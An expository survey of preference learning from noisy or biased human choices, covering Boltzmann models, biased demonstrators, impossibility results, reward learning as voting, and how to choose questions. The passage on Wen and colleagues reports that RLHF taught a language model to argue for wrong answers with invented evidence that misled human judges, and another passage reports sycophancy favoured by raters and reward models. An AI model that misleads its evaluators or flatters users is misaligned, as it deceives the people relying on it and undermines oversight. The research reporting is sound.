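The encouraging result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the model's divergence from the person's behaviour. With unlimited data, the argument is short:

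1. The analyst picks the parameter with the lowest average loss, where the loss is minus the log-probability of each observed action under the assumed model.
2. No model can have a lower average loss than the person's actual choice probabilities. The loss at the true parameter therefore exceeds the lowest loss by at most the divergence at the true parameter.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, a parameter at distance d from the minimum has a loss at least cd²/2 higher.
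4. So cd²/2 is at most the divergence, and d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

This version of the argument requires only the analyst's own model to be log-concave, which the analyst can check. But planning can violate this condition. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound also applies to the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%.

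The bound on the divergence that short-sightedness causes is too loose for most practical purposes. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 for the person and 0.98 for the model, the bound is 500. Even a model that picks among the five actions at random diverges from anyone's behaviour by at most about 1.6.

The experiments are more reassuring. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with lava, where each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The simulated people underestimated this chance or cared too little about later rewards. In all three grids, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these players and gradually mixed its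 behaviour into a nearly optimal model. The inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate as the model came closer to the players' behaviour. However, the researchers inferred only one number in each experiment, so the results may not hold for rewards with many parameters.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that if a model's choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a reward at almost the maximum distance from the true one. The disagreement comes partly from different measures of distance. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.01 and another prefers B to A by 0.01. With beta equal to 1, the first picks A 50.25% of the time and the second picks it 49.75% of the time. The squared distance between their rewards is tiny, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1 because the rewards rank the options in opposite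 ways.

The squared distance is the better guide if choices are near-even because people barely care, but not if they are near-even because the task is confusing.

### Biased people can be informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people who plan badly in a consistent way. The simulated people overestimate their control over events, expect good or bad luck, feel losses more strongly than gains, remember only the best moment of an experience, or neglect later rewards. The paper uses 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculates how much probability an analyst would give to the true reward after watching up to 30 actions.

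An analyst who knew the bias exactly could often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every bias except the one based on losses and gains. Boltzmann noise also helped, because the frequency of mistakes then shows how large the differences in reward are.

Short-sightedness made drivers' preferences easier to infer in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The analyst had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever the weight, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the analyst's uncertainty. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed 50% of the uncertainty.

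These benefits disappear if the analyst gets the bias wrong. In work by Chan and colleagues, an analyst who treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with a beta of 10 sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs.

Suppose a person can walk to a nearby reward of 1 or a distant reward of 4, but plans too few steps ahead to notice the distant one. The analyst initially gives equal probability to the distant reward being 4 or 0.5. If the analyst assumes Boltzmann choice with beta equal to 1 and ignores discounting, each walk to the nearby reward favours 0.5 by about 13 to 1. After two walks, the analyst gives the true value of 4 a probability of about 0.6%, and further walks lower it. An analyst who knew how far ahead the person looks would stay at 50% after any number of these walks.

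Assuming only better-than-even accuracy wouldn't help here, because the person takes the worse action every time. An approximate model of the bias might help. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the Boltzmann model, because fixing beta at 10 makes the analyst very confident. Learning beta from data might have narrowed the gap.

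*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how much reward each person loses through their mistakes, without modelling the bias. The analyst keeps every reward function consistent with these limits. Suppose the short-sighted walker loses at most 3.5 by going to the nearby reward, and another person loses at most 0.5 by going to the distant one. The distant reward is then worth between 0.5 less and 3.5 more than the nearby one, a range that contains the true difference of 3.

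This method needs no formula for the noise, but the analyst has to know the limits. If the analyst had assumed that the walker loses at most 1, the range would have excluded the true value. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies any set of limits, so the method can't rule out that the walker is indifferent without a further assumption.

### People who are still learning

Some people choose badly at first because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer sees which films the person picks but not how much they enjoy each one.

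One way to model such a person is to assume no regret, which means that the average reward they lose by not always choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. If the total loss after T choices is √T, for example, the average loss is 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The assumption puts no other restriction on how the person learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it reveals only the preferred action in each state. A viewer who always picks thrillers has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, but also has none if all films are equally good. No method can tell these cases apart, so the error in the estimated rewards may never shrink. Predicting good choices is much easier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always recommends the viewer's previous choice loses at most 1 more in total than the viewer does. With several states, the observer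 can recommend the person's last action in the current state.

Assuming that a viewer has no regret tells us even less about their preferences than assuming bounded accuracy on every pair of films, which would let us rank all the films. A viewer who has settled on thrillers has no reason to compare comedies with documentaries, so a recommender would have no basis for choosing between those two when no thrillers are available.

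The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann model and their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. An observer who knows beta can then estimate each action's value from the share of times the person has taken it. If the person's total estimation error grows like √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T. However, the bound on the observer's error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it is 100 times looser if that probability is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in 10.

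The Boltzmann model also implies that a person keeps choosing inferior films at a steady rate, even after learning exactly how much they like each one. If a real viewer stops watching comedies once they know they prefer thrillers, comedies' share of the films they have watched falls towards zero. An observer who assumes a fixed beta will then keep lowering their estimate of how much the viewer likes comedies, although the viewer may like them almost as much as thrillers.

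## Common mistakes and divided populations

The short-sighted walker goes to the nearer reward every time, so watching more walks only makes an observer surer of the wrong conclusion. A crowd can mislead in the same way if most of its members make the same mistake. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking a confident but wrong answer over the correct one. A majority of 11 raters then picks the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

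Bounded accuracy is false for this pair, and assuming a noise formula doesn't help. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the wrong answer a utility about 0.41 higher than the correct one, and more ratings only make that estimate more precise. As in the earlier examples, knowing how often raters agree isn't enough to detect the problem.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) documented such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used human feedback to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. Participants could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a separate test, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program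 worked.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but it made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing to participants.

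These figures are averages, but bounded accuracy has to hold on each question. An average of 70.2% is possible only if a typical participant was more likely than not to approve the wrong answer on at least 40% of the questions. Before training, all three averages were below 50%, so a researcher who checked then would have found that bounded accuracy held on average. Training then rewarded the model for answers that people approve of, which favours wrong answers that people mistake for correct ones.

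The approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which are probably harder than most. Across all questions, participants were wrong 58.5% of the time with the first reward and 48.2% with the second. Participants were also short of time, whereas the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people judging persuasive arguments would still choose the wrong answers after careful thought.

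Flattery seems to mislead raters less consistently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly chatbot answers validated users' claims. They then calculated how often raters chose the more validating answer, minus how often they chose the less validating one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
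|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The figure of 23.4 points suggests that Chatbot Arena users often reward answers that validate them when they should correct them. But the two answers being compared usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also be better in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people favoured sycophantic answers only about half the time, which doesn't indicate a strong general taste for flattery. Language models acting as judges favoured them about 75–85% of the time.

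Errors of this kind occur in reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user stated a wrong view, and found that agreement received a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of them. On the rest, the models favoured correction or were neutral, so a developer can't fix the problem by assuming that raters always like flattery.

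### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Wen and colleagues could count mistakes because they had an answer key. Nobody has an answer key for what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without one, no amount of observation can separate what people want from how they go wrong:

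1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all their biases. An observer sees only the actions.
2. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner could produce the observed actions whatever the reward is. Even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves in every situation therefore rules out no reward.
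3. When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One general measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A planner and a reward together reproduce the person's behaviour, so describing them takes about as long a program as describing the behaviour, or longer. But adding a few instructions to a description of the behaviour is enough to state that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment.
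5. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.
6. A realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

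Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone can't supply.

Armstrong and Mindermann's second step is a short proof. The fourth and fifth steps hold for programming languages that can express basic operations briefly, but not for every language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation has the shortest program. The sixth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and that one person's view can change with the order of the questions.

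The conclusion holds even if the sixth step is wrong, because by the fifth, two opposite rewards are already about equally simple. Watching more people doesn't help, since an observer can reverse everyone's rewards and planners at once. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's goals and weaknesses every day and often agree, and infer that people must share some normative assumptions.

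### What bounded accuracy adds

Bounded accuracy is a normative assumption in the sense that it restricts the planner, and so determines which way to read a majority. Suppose a shopper buys chocolate at the checkout on 80% of visits. The table shows which explanations of this behavior are consistent with bounded accuracy.

| Explanation | Compatible with bounded accuracy? |
|---|---|
| The shopper wants chocolate and sometimes forgets it | Yes |
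| The shopper is indifferent and buys it out of habit | Only without the rule for ties |
| The shopper wants to avoid chocolate but always does the opposite of what they want | No |
| The shopper wants to avoid chocolate but usually gives in to temptation | No |

Assuming better-than-even accuracy is enough to learn which of two options a person prefers, if the assumption is true. But it rules out ordinary temptation as well as the perverse planner, and the person's choices can't show whether ruling them out was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann reject noisy rationality, the Boltzmann model's account of mistakes, as too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias. Assuming only better-than-even accuracy removes the need for the Boltzmann formula but still rules out any bias strong enough to make someone usually choose the worse option.

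An analyst can make a narrower assumption, that people usually choose correctly under certain conditions, and treat their behaviour under other conditions as evidence of bias. Wen and colleagues in effect did this when they treated the answers people gave without a time limit as correct. Similarly, the analyst might trust a shopping list written at home over the shopper's purchases at the checkout. If the shopper buys chocolate that the list usually leaves out, the analyst will conclude that the shopper gives in to temptation. But the list might instead show what the shopper thinks they ought to want. The analyst has to make a judgment about the person to decide which to trust, and can't settle the question by observing more purchases.

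### A majority against the average

Bounded accuracy can also fail for a group even if it holds for every member. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which people choose between a new option and an alternative that everyone values at zero. Suppose 70% value the new option at +1, 30% value it at −3, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Group | Utility of the new option | How often they pick it |
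|---|---|---|
| 70% of people | +1 | 73.1% |
| 30% of people | −3 | 4.7% |
| Everyone | −0.2 on average | 52.6% |

The new option is worse on average, but it wins about 53% of choices. A logistic fit to the pooled choices gives it a utility of +0.10. Maximum score estimation, which uses only the direction of each choice, also ranks it higher. Both methods get the sign of its average utility wrong, and more data would make an analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

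If the 30% valued the new option at −100 instead of −3, the average would drop to −29.3, yet the option would still win 51.2% of choices. The minority already rejects it almost every time at −3, so a stronger dislike can barely change their choices.

An analyst who knew which group each answer came from could fit the groups separately, recover +1 and −3, and average them. More generally, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a developer who can weight each person's answers separately can make a standard fit converge to any weighted average of the people's preferences. If the answers are anonymous, the fit has at most one possible result, no matter how the developer chooses the questions.

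The average depends on an assumption about noise, because choices don't separate utility from beta. Suppose the 30% value the new option at −1 and have three times everyone else's beta. They would make the same choices, but the average would now be +0.4 and the majority would be right. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that averaging utilities requires them to be comparable between people. Their model makes them comparable by assuming that everyone has the same decision threshold, which amounts to assuming the same beta.

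People can also reasonably disagree about whether average utility is what matters. Aouad and colleagues defend it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives the sum of individual utilities from conditions on how individuals and society should rank lotteries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open whether developers should aim for average utility, the utility of a particular group, a separate utility for each person, or a compromise that protects against bad outcomes. A developer who wants to respect majorities has no reason to call the 53% result an error, although the majority's preference doesn't show how much good or harm an option does.

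### Reward learning as a vote

Standard reward learning pools answers from many raters, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers.

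One example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while some low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the earlier result about total wins also holds for a population. When every pair comes up equally often, the fit ranks options by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count.

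Suppose an office is choosing a lunch, and nobody makes mistakes. 60% of the staff rank curry first, then pasta, then salad. The other 40% rank pasta first, then salad, then curry. Curry beats each of the other two 60% of the time, and pasta always beats salad. The average win rates are 60% for curry, 70% for pasta and 20% for salad, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts pasta first. The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices puts curry first. If the office drops salad, the fit also puts curry first, although nobody's view of curry or pasta has changed.

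With the same choices, either dish could have the higher average utility. Pasta does if the 60% only slightly prefer curry and the others hate it, but curry does if the 60% love it and the others hardly care.

Because the fit works like a vote, raters can gain by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer salad to pasta, pasta's average win rate falls to 40% and salad's rises to 50%, so curry comes first with 60%. Such a lie looks exactly like a mistake or an unusual taste. It also breaks the link between preferences and choices that both bounded accuracy and the noise formulas rely on.

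Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged whether answers avoided complying with harmful requests. The model was more uncertain where the two aims conflicted, even though it wasn't told which instructions each rater had received. Developers can treat this uncertainty as a sign that raters are using different standards, but they still have to decide how to weigh those standards.

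### How much average utility a method can lose

In the lunch example nobody makes mistakes, so the choices carry no information about intensity. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, how often people err depends on how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that even then, unlimited data need not reveal the average when each person answers only one question.

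The proof uses a population in which every pair of options splits evenly. Suppose everyone has a beta of 5 and utilities between 0 and 1. About 20% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special option meets any other, the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, which comes to 50% overall. The other options also split evenly among themselves. The data therefore look like coin flips, so no method can tell which option is special, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and that of each other option is 0.08.

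Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves its distortion. With many options and one answer per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when beta is 1, 2.5 when beta is 5, and 5 when beta is 10, so the possible loss is larger when people choose more reliably. For small utility differences, the logistic curve is almost straight, so averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. For large differences the curve flattens, as it did for the minority who valued an option at −3 or −100.

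One method matches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other mix. Gölz and colleagues prove the guarantee by comparing the logistic curve with straight lines:

1. For utilities between 0 and 1, a person's chance of picking x over y exceeds 1/2 by at most β × (L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y)). Here L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β.
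2. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of utilities, so the inequality also holds for a whole population, with average utilities in place of individual ones.
3. If x wins at least half the time against y, the right-hand side can't be negative. The average utility of y is then at most L/ℓ times that of x.
4. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against whatever has the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above.

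Without a penalty for distance from a reference model, the distortion of standard reward learning is provably at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 when beta is 5. With a limit on distance, the distortion can grow exponentially with beta. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers with one that the trained model can hardly ever give. The learned reward then predicts those comparisons well but may misorder the answers that the model can choose between. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the limit on distance.

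These worst-case results don't show which method does better for a particular population. In the lunch example, Nash learning would always select curry, which is the worse choice if the 40% hate it. The lower limit for all methods assumes that each person gives one answer. If each person gives several, Gölz and colleagues prove the limit only for methods that rarely pick an option that loses to every other option. A method that tracks which answers came from the same person might do better.

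### When the majority follows the average

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every group that values an option some amount above the average, an equally large group must value it the same amount below. The 70/30 population fails this condition, because 70% of people are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. The population that Gölz and colleagues constructed also fails it.

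Under symmetry, the majority always favours the option with the higher average utility. The proof is short:

1. Take two options, x and y, with the same average utility. If one group of people prefers x by some amount, an equally large group prefers y by that amount.
2. On the logistic curve, the chances that members of these two groups pick x add up to 1. The population as a whole therefore picks x half the time.
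3. Now raise everyone's utility for x by the same amount. Everyone becomes more likely to pick x, so x wins more than half the time. If we lower it instead, x wins less than half the time.

The argument requires the difference in utility between the two options to be symmetric, which is a slightly stronger condition than symmetry in each option's utilities separately. Suppose three equal groups value x at −1, 0 and 1, and y at 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Each option's utilities are symmetric around zero, but two of the three groups prefer y, and x wins only 47% of choices. If utility is a weighted sum of features, symmetry in the full set of weights rules out cases like this.

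With symmetry, the population behaves like one person who satisfies bounded accuracy and whose utility is the population average. Aouad and colleagues can therefore apply maximum score to the pooled choices, and they call this method the sign estimator.

Under symmetry, a logistic fit would also get the direction right for a single pair. The two methods differ when the analyst pools many pairs to estimate feature weights. Suppose half of readers give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, while the other half give detail 0 and humour 1, so the average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for humour. If both features vary independently and normally, with the same spread, a logistic fit gives humour about 23% of the weight it gives detail, because it gives less influence to people who choose more consistently. Here, the first group counts only about two thirds as much as the second. The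 sign estimator converges to the correct weights, with zero for humour.

The drawback is the slow convergence of maximum score. Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3). To make the search practical, they replace the count with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training.

### A test on 200 simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 digital twins, language-model imitations of real Americans based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, using 43,834 pairs of answers. From these probabilities they estimated 2,880 feature weights for each persona. They treated the average weights across the 200 personas as the truth and simulated individual choices from each persona's own weights.

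With 200,000 choices, the standard logistic fit was about 63° away from the true average weights and the sign estimator about 41°. The sign estimator also disagreed less often with the true average about which answer was better, though the paper's figures for this vary slightly. Disagreement fell from 12% to 8% in the abstract, from roughly 13% to less than 8% in the results section, and from 11.60% to 8.21% in an appendix table. The reduction is about 40% in the results section but 29% in the table.

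An angle of 41° is still large. It would mean disagreement on about 23% of pairs if the differences between answers pointed equally in all directions. The actual figure is much lower, so the remaining error must be mostly in features on which these answers rarely differ. A language model trained on the estimated reward might produce answers that differ more on those features, which could increase disagreement.

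Simulated personas are useful here because, unlike with real raters, the researchers know the average they are trying to recover. The personas' weights were not exactly symmetric, so the test also shows that the method still works when its main assumption is somewhat violated. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, the gap between the two methods grew.

But the test can't show that real raters differ in a roughly symmetric way. All the personas' judgments came from one language model, which may make people seem more alike than they are. On a typical pair, two personas' probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points. The twins predict people's answers to other survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but judging chatbot answers is a different task. The simulated choices also followed the logistic curve with the same beta for everyone, so the test didn't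 cover comparisons between careful and careless people. And since the researchers defined the personas' preferences by what GPT-4o-mini reported, a mistake that all the personas shared would have counted as part of their true preferences.

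## What to ask and what else to record

An analyst who can choose the questions, or record more than the answers, doesn't need to assume as much about people's mistakes. But the best questions depend on the kind of mistakes people make, so an analyst who assumes the wrong kind will also waste questions.

### Searching by halves

Suppose an analyst knows that a person would need to be paid between £0 and £40 to accept an extra hour of commuting, and wants a more exact figure. If the person never made a mistake, the analyst could first offer a job that pays £20 for each extra hour, then one that pays £10 or £30 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer would halve the range, and ten questions would narrow it to about 4p.

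If the person gives one wrong answer, this search moves permanently into the wrong half. The analyst can avoid this by keeping a probability for every possible cost and never ruling any out. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) uses such a method, called probabilistic bisection. Suppose the person answers every question correctly 80% of the time, and all costs are equally likely at first.

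1. The analyst offers £20, which splits the probability in half. The person accepts, which suggests that the cost is below £20. The analyst multiplies the probability of every cost below £20 by 1.6 and of every cost above it by 0.4, so the lower half now has 80% of the total.
2. The point that splits the new probabilities in half is £12.50, so the analyst offers that next. The person refuses. The analyst multiplies the probability of every cost above £12.50 by 1.6 and of every cost below it by 0.4.
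3. The halfway point is now about £17.20, which becomes the next offer.

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, study errors that don't depend on how far apart the options are. They prove that, with such errors, the question that removes the most uncertainty now is also the best one for the search as a whole. A perfect answer that halves the range removes one bit of uncertainty. At 80% accuracy, each answer removes about 0.28 bits, so it takes about 36 answers to remove as much uncertainty as ten perfect ones.

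### When close questions are coin flips

The search keeps moving towards offers that the person finds almost as good as the alternative. This does no harm if the error rate is constant, but under a logistic model people answer these questions least reliably. The table compares the two models for a person who is 80% accurate when an offer is £5 away from the true cost.

| Distance of the offer from the true cost | Accuracy with constant error | Accuracy on the logistic curve |
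|---|---|---|
| £10 | 80% | 94% |
| £5 | 80% | 80% |
| £1 | 80% | 57% |
| 10p | 80% | 50.7% |

Even an analyst who knows this logistic curve needs about 52 answers near the true cost for a standard error of £1, and about 5,200 for one of 10p. With constant error, the same tenfold gain in precision takes only about 12 more answers. Offers further from the true cost wouldn't help on the logistic curve, because the analyst could usually predict the answer.

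Suppose the analyst assumes a constant accuracy of 80%, but the person follows the logistic curve. The analyst still multiplies half the probability by 1.6 and the other half by 0.4 after every answer. The probabilities therefore narrow by 0.28 bits per question on average, even when the answers are coin flips. After 36 questions, the analyst believes they know the cost to within a few pence. But even the best use of 36 answers from this person would leave a standard error of about £1.20. The analyst used many of the questions to try to distinguish between figures that differ by pennies, which this person's answers can't do.

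The opposite mistake also wastes questions. Suppose an analyst assumes the logistic curve, but the person is 80% accurate on every question. The analyst wants to know whether the cost is £1 above or £1 below a certain offer. Under the logistic curve, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so to be 95% sure, the analyst keeps asking until one answer is 11 ahead of the other, which takes about 18 questions. An analyst who knew that accuracy was constant would change the odds by a factor of 4 with each answer and stop at a lead of 3, after about 5 questions.

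### Searching without a noise formula

Robertson and colleagues also describe a search that works with either kind of error. The analyst repeats each question until the majority is convincing, then updates the probabilities. If each majority may be wrong at most 5% of the time, their rule lets the analyst stop after ten answers if all ten agree. Otherwise, the analyst keeps asking until one answer has a large enough lead, such as 26 after 50 answers or 38 after 100. Easy questions end quickly, so most of the answers go to close ones.

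This search requires bounded accuracy, independent answers and a limit on how fast accuracy falls to 50% near the true cost. Robertson and colleagues prove that the error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2) if the margin above 50% is at least proportional to the distance from the true cost, as it is near indifference on the logistic curve. Maximum score makes similar assumptions but uses offers chosen in advance, and its error shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/3). So when there is only one unknown number, an analyst who can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers gets nearly the rate that otherwise requires a noise formula.

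Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, so the analyst should change the jobs but keep the same pay per extra hour of commuting. Robertson and colleagues similarly use different cases with nearly the same trade-off, but they tested the method only on simulated people.

### Asking the same thing in an easier way

Two questions can divide the possibilities in the same way, but one can be easier to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner wants it to move at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. To find out whether the ideal speed is above or below 5, a programmer could have the robot demonstrate either 4.9 and 5.1 or 2.5 and 7.5, and ask the owner which speed is better. The owner could hardly tell 4.9 from 5.1, so the second pair would be easier to compare.

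Suppose the owner loses 1 unit of utility for every metre per second away from the ideal speed, and follows the Boltzmann model with beta equal to 1. An owner whose ideal is 8 picks 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, but picks 7.5 over 2.5 more than 99% of the time. If all ideal speeds are equally likely, the close comparison removes about 0.007 bits of uncertainty about the ideal and the wide one removes about 0.74, roughly a hundred times as much. An analyst who assumed a constant error rate would expect both comparisons to be equally informative and would have no reason to avoid the close one.

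When Bıyık and colleagues wrote, a popular way to choose questions was volume removal, which favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. They prove that a question with two identical options is ideal by this measure, because the answer is a coin flip. They recommend instead maximising information gain, which is how unpredictable the answer is minus the unpredictability that would remain even if the analyst knew the person's preferences. A question with two identical options scores zero on this measure, because all of its unpredictability would remain.

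In simulations of four control tasks, three involving a robot or a car, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot arm. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from information gain.

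Information gain can identify easy questions only if the model of human error is right, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In the commuting example, an analyst who trusts the Boltzmann model would raise the stakes by asking about a job with 40 extra hours of commuting instead of 10, at the same pay per hour. This makes the difference in utility four times as large, so the model predicts more reliable answers. But if accuracy depends on the difference in value divided by the dissimilarity, as *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* proposes, raising the stakes this way doesn't change accuracy.

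### Errors that depend on the options

How errors are spread across questions can matter as much as how many there are. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used comparisons between pairs of movements to train simulated robots to walk or run. A program supplied the correct answers and then reversed between 10% and 40% of them. In some trials, it was equally likely to reverse any answer. In others, it reversed answers about particular kinds of pairs, such as movements that looked alike or that the reward model scored similarly. The researchers mainly used RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong answers and was designed for errors that are equally likely on every pair.

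The table shows the average final score when 30% of the answers were wrong. Higher scores are better.

| Which answers were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar learned rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with similar movements and similar learned rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Li and colleagues tested eight patterns of error on the three robots. When 10% of answers were wrong, patterned errors led to lower scores than random ones in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The results were less consistent at higher error rates, with patterned errors leading to lower scores in 11 of 24 comparisons at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Each score averages only five runs, and the standard deviations in the table's nine cases range from about 80 to 190, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is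 that a method that copes well with random errors may not cope with patterned ones. Methods that did not try to remove errors often did better than RIME, which was not the best method in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the Quadruped tests.

The program also probably made more errors on pairs with similar learned rewards than people would. It reversed every answer when the difference in learned reward was below a certain threshold, so it was always wrong on those pairs. People who can't tell two movements apart would still be right about half the time. The program's errors on those pairs violate bounded accuracy, which a 30% chance of error on every pair would satisfy.

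Li and colleagues also replaced the program with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of language models that can process images. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest model answered 46% of the comparisons incorrectly. A system trained on its answers still scored −201, while one trained with the same share of random errors scored only −2,237. They explain that most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little damage. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its errors did more harm than random ones. The system trained on its answers scored −158, compared with −22 for the one trained with random errors. The larger model's results come from a single run.

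An analyst who keeps asking about close pairs will run into this kind of error more often than one who picks pairs at random. This mostly wastes questions if the errors come from nearly equal options, but if people always misjudge certain close pairs, it also produces a disproportionate number of misleading answers.

### Learning from an emergency-room doctor

Sometimes an analyst can only watch people make decisions, not ask them questions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that these decisions can reveal more about a person's preferences when the person doesn't know the right answer. The paper studies inverse decision theory, which uses the risks someone takes to infer how bad they consider different mistakes.

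Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, given the symptoms and test results. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from not treating someone who is. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so we can make them add up to 1. Correct decisions have zero loss.

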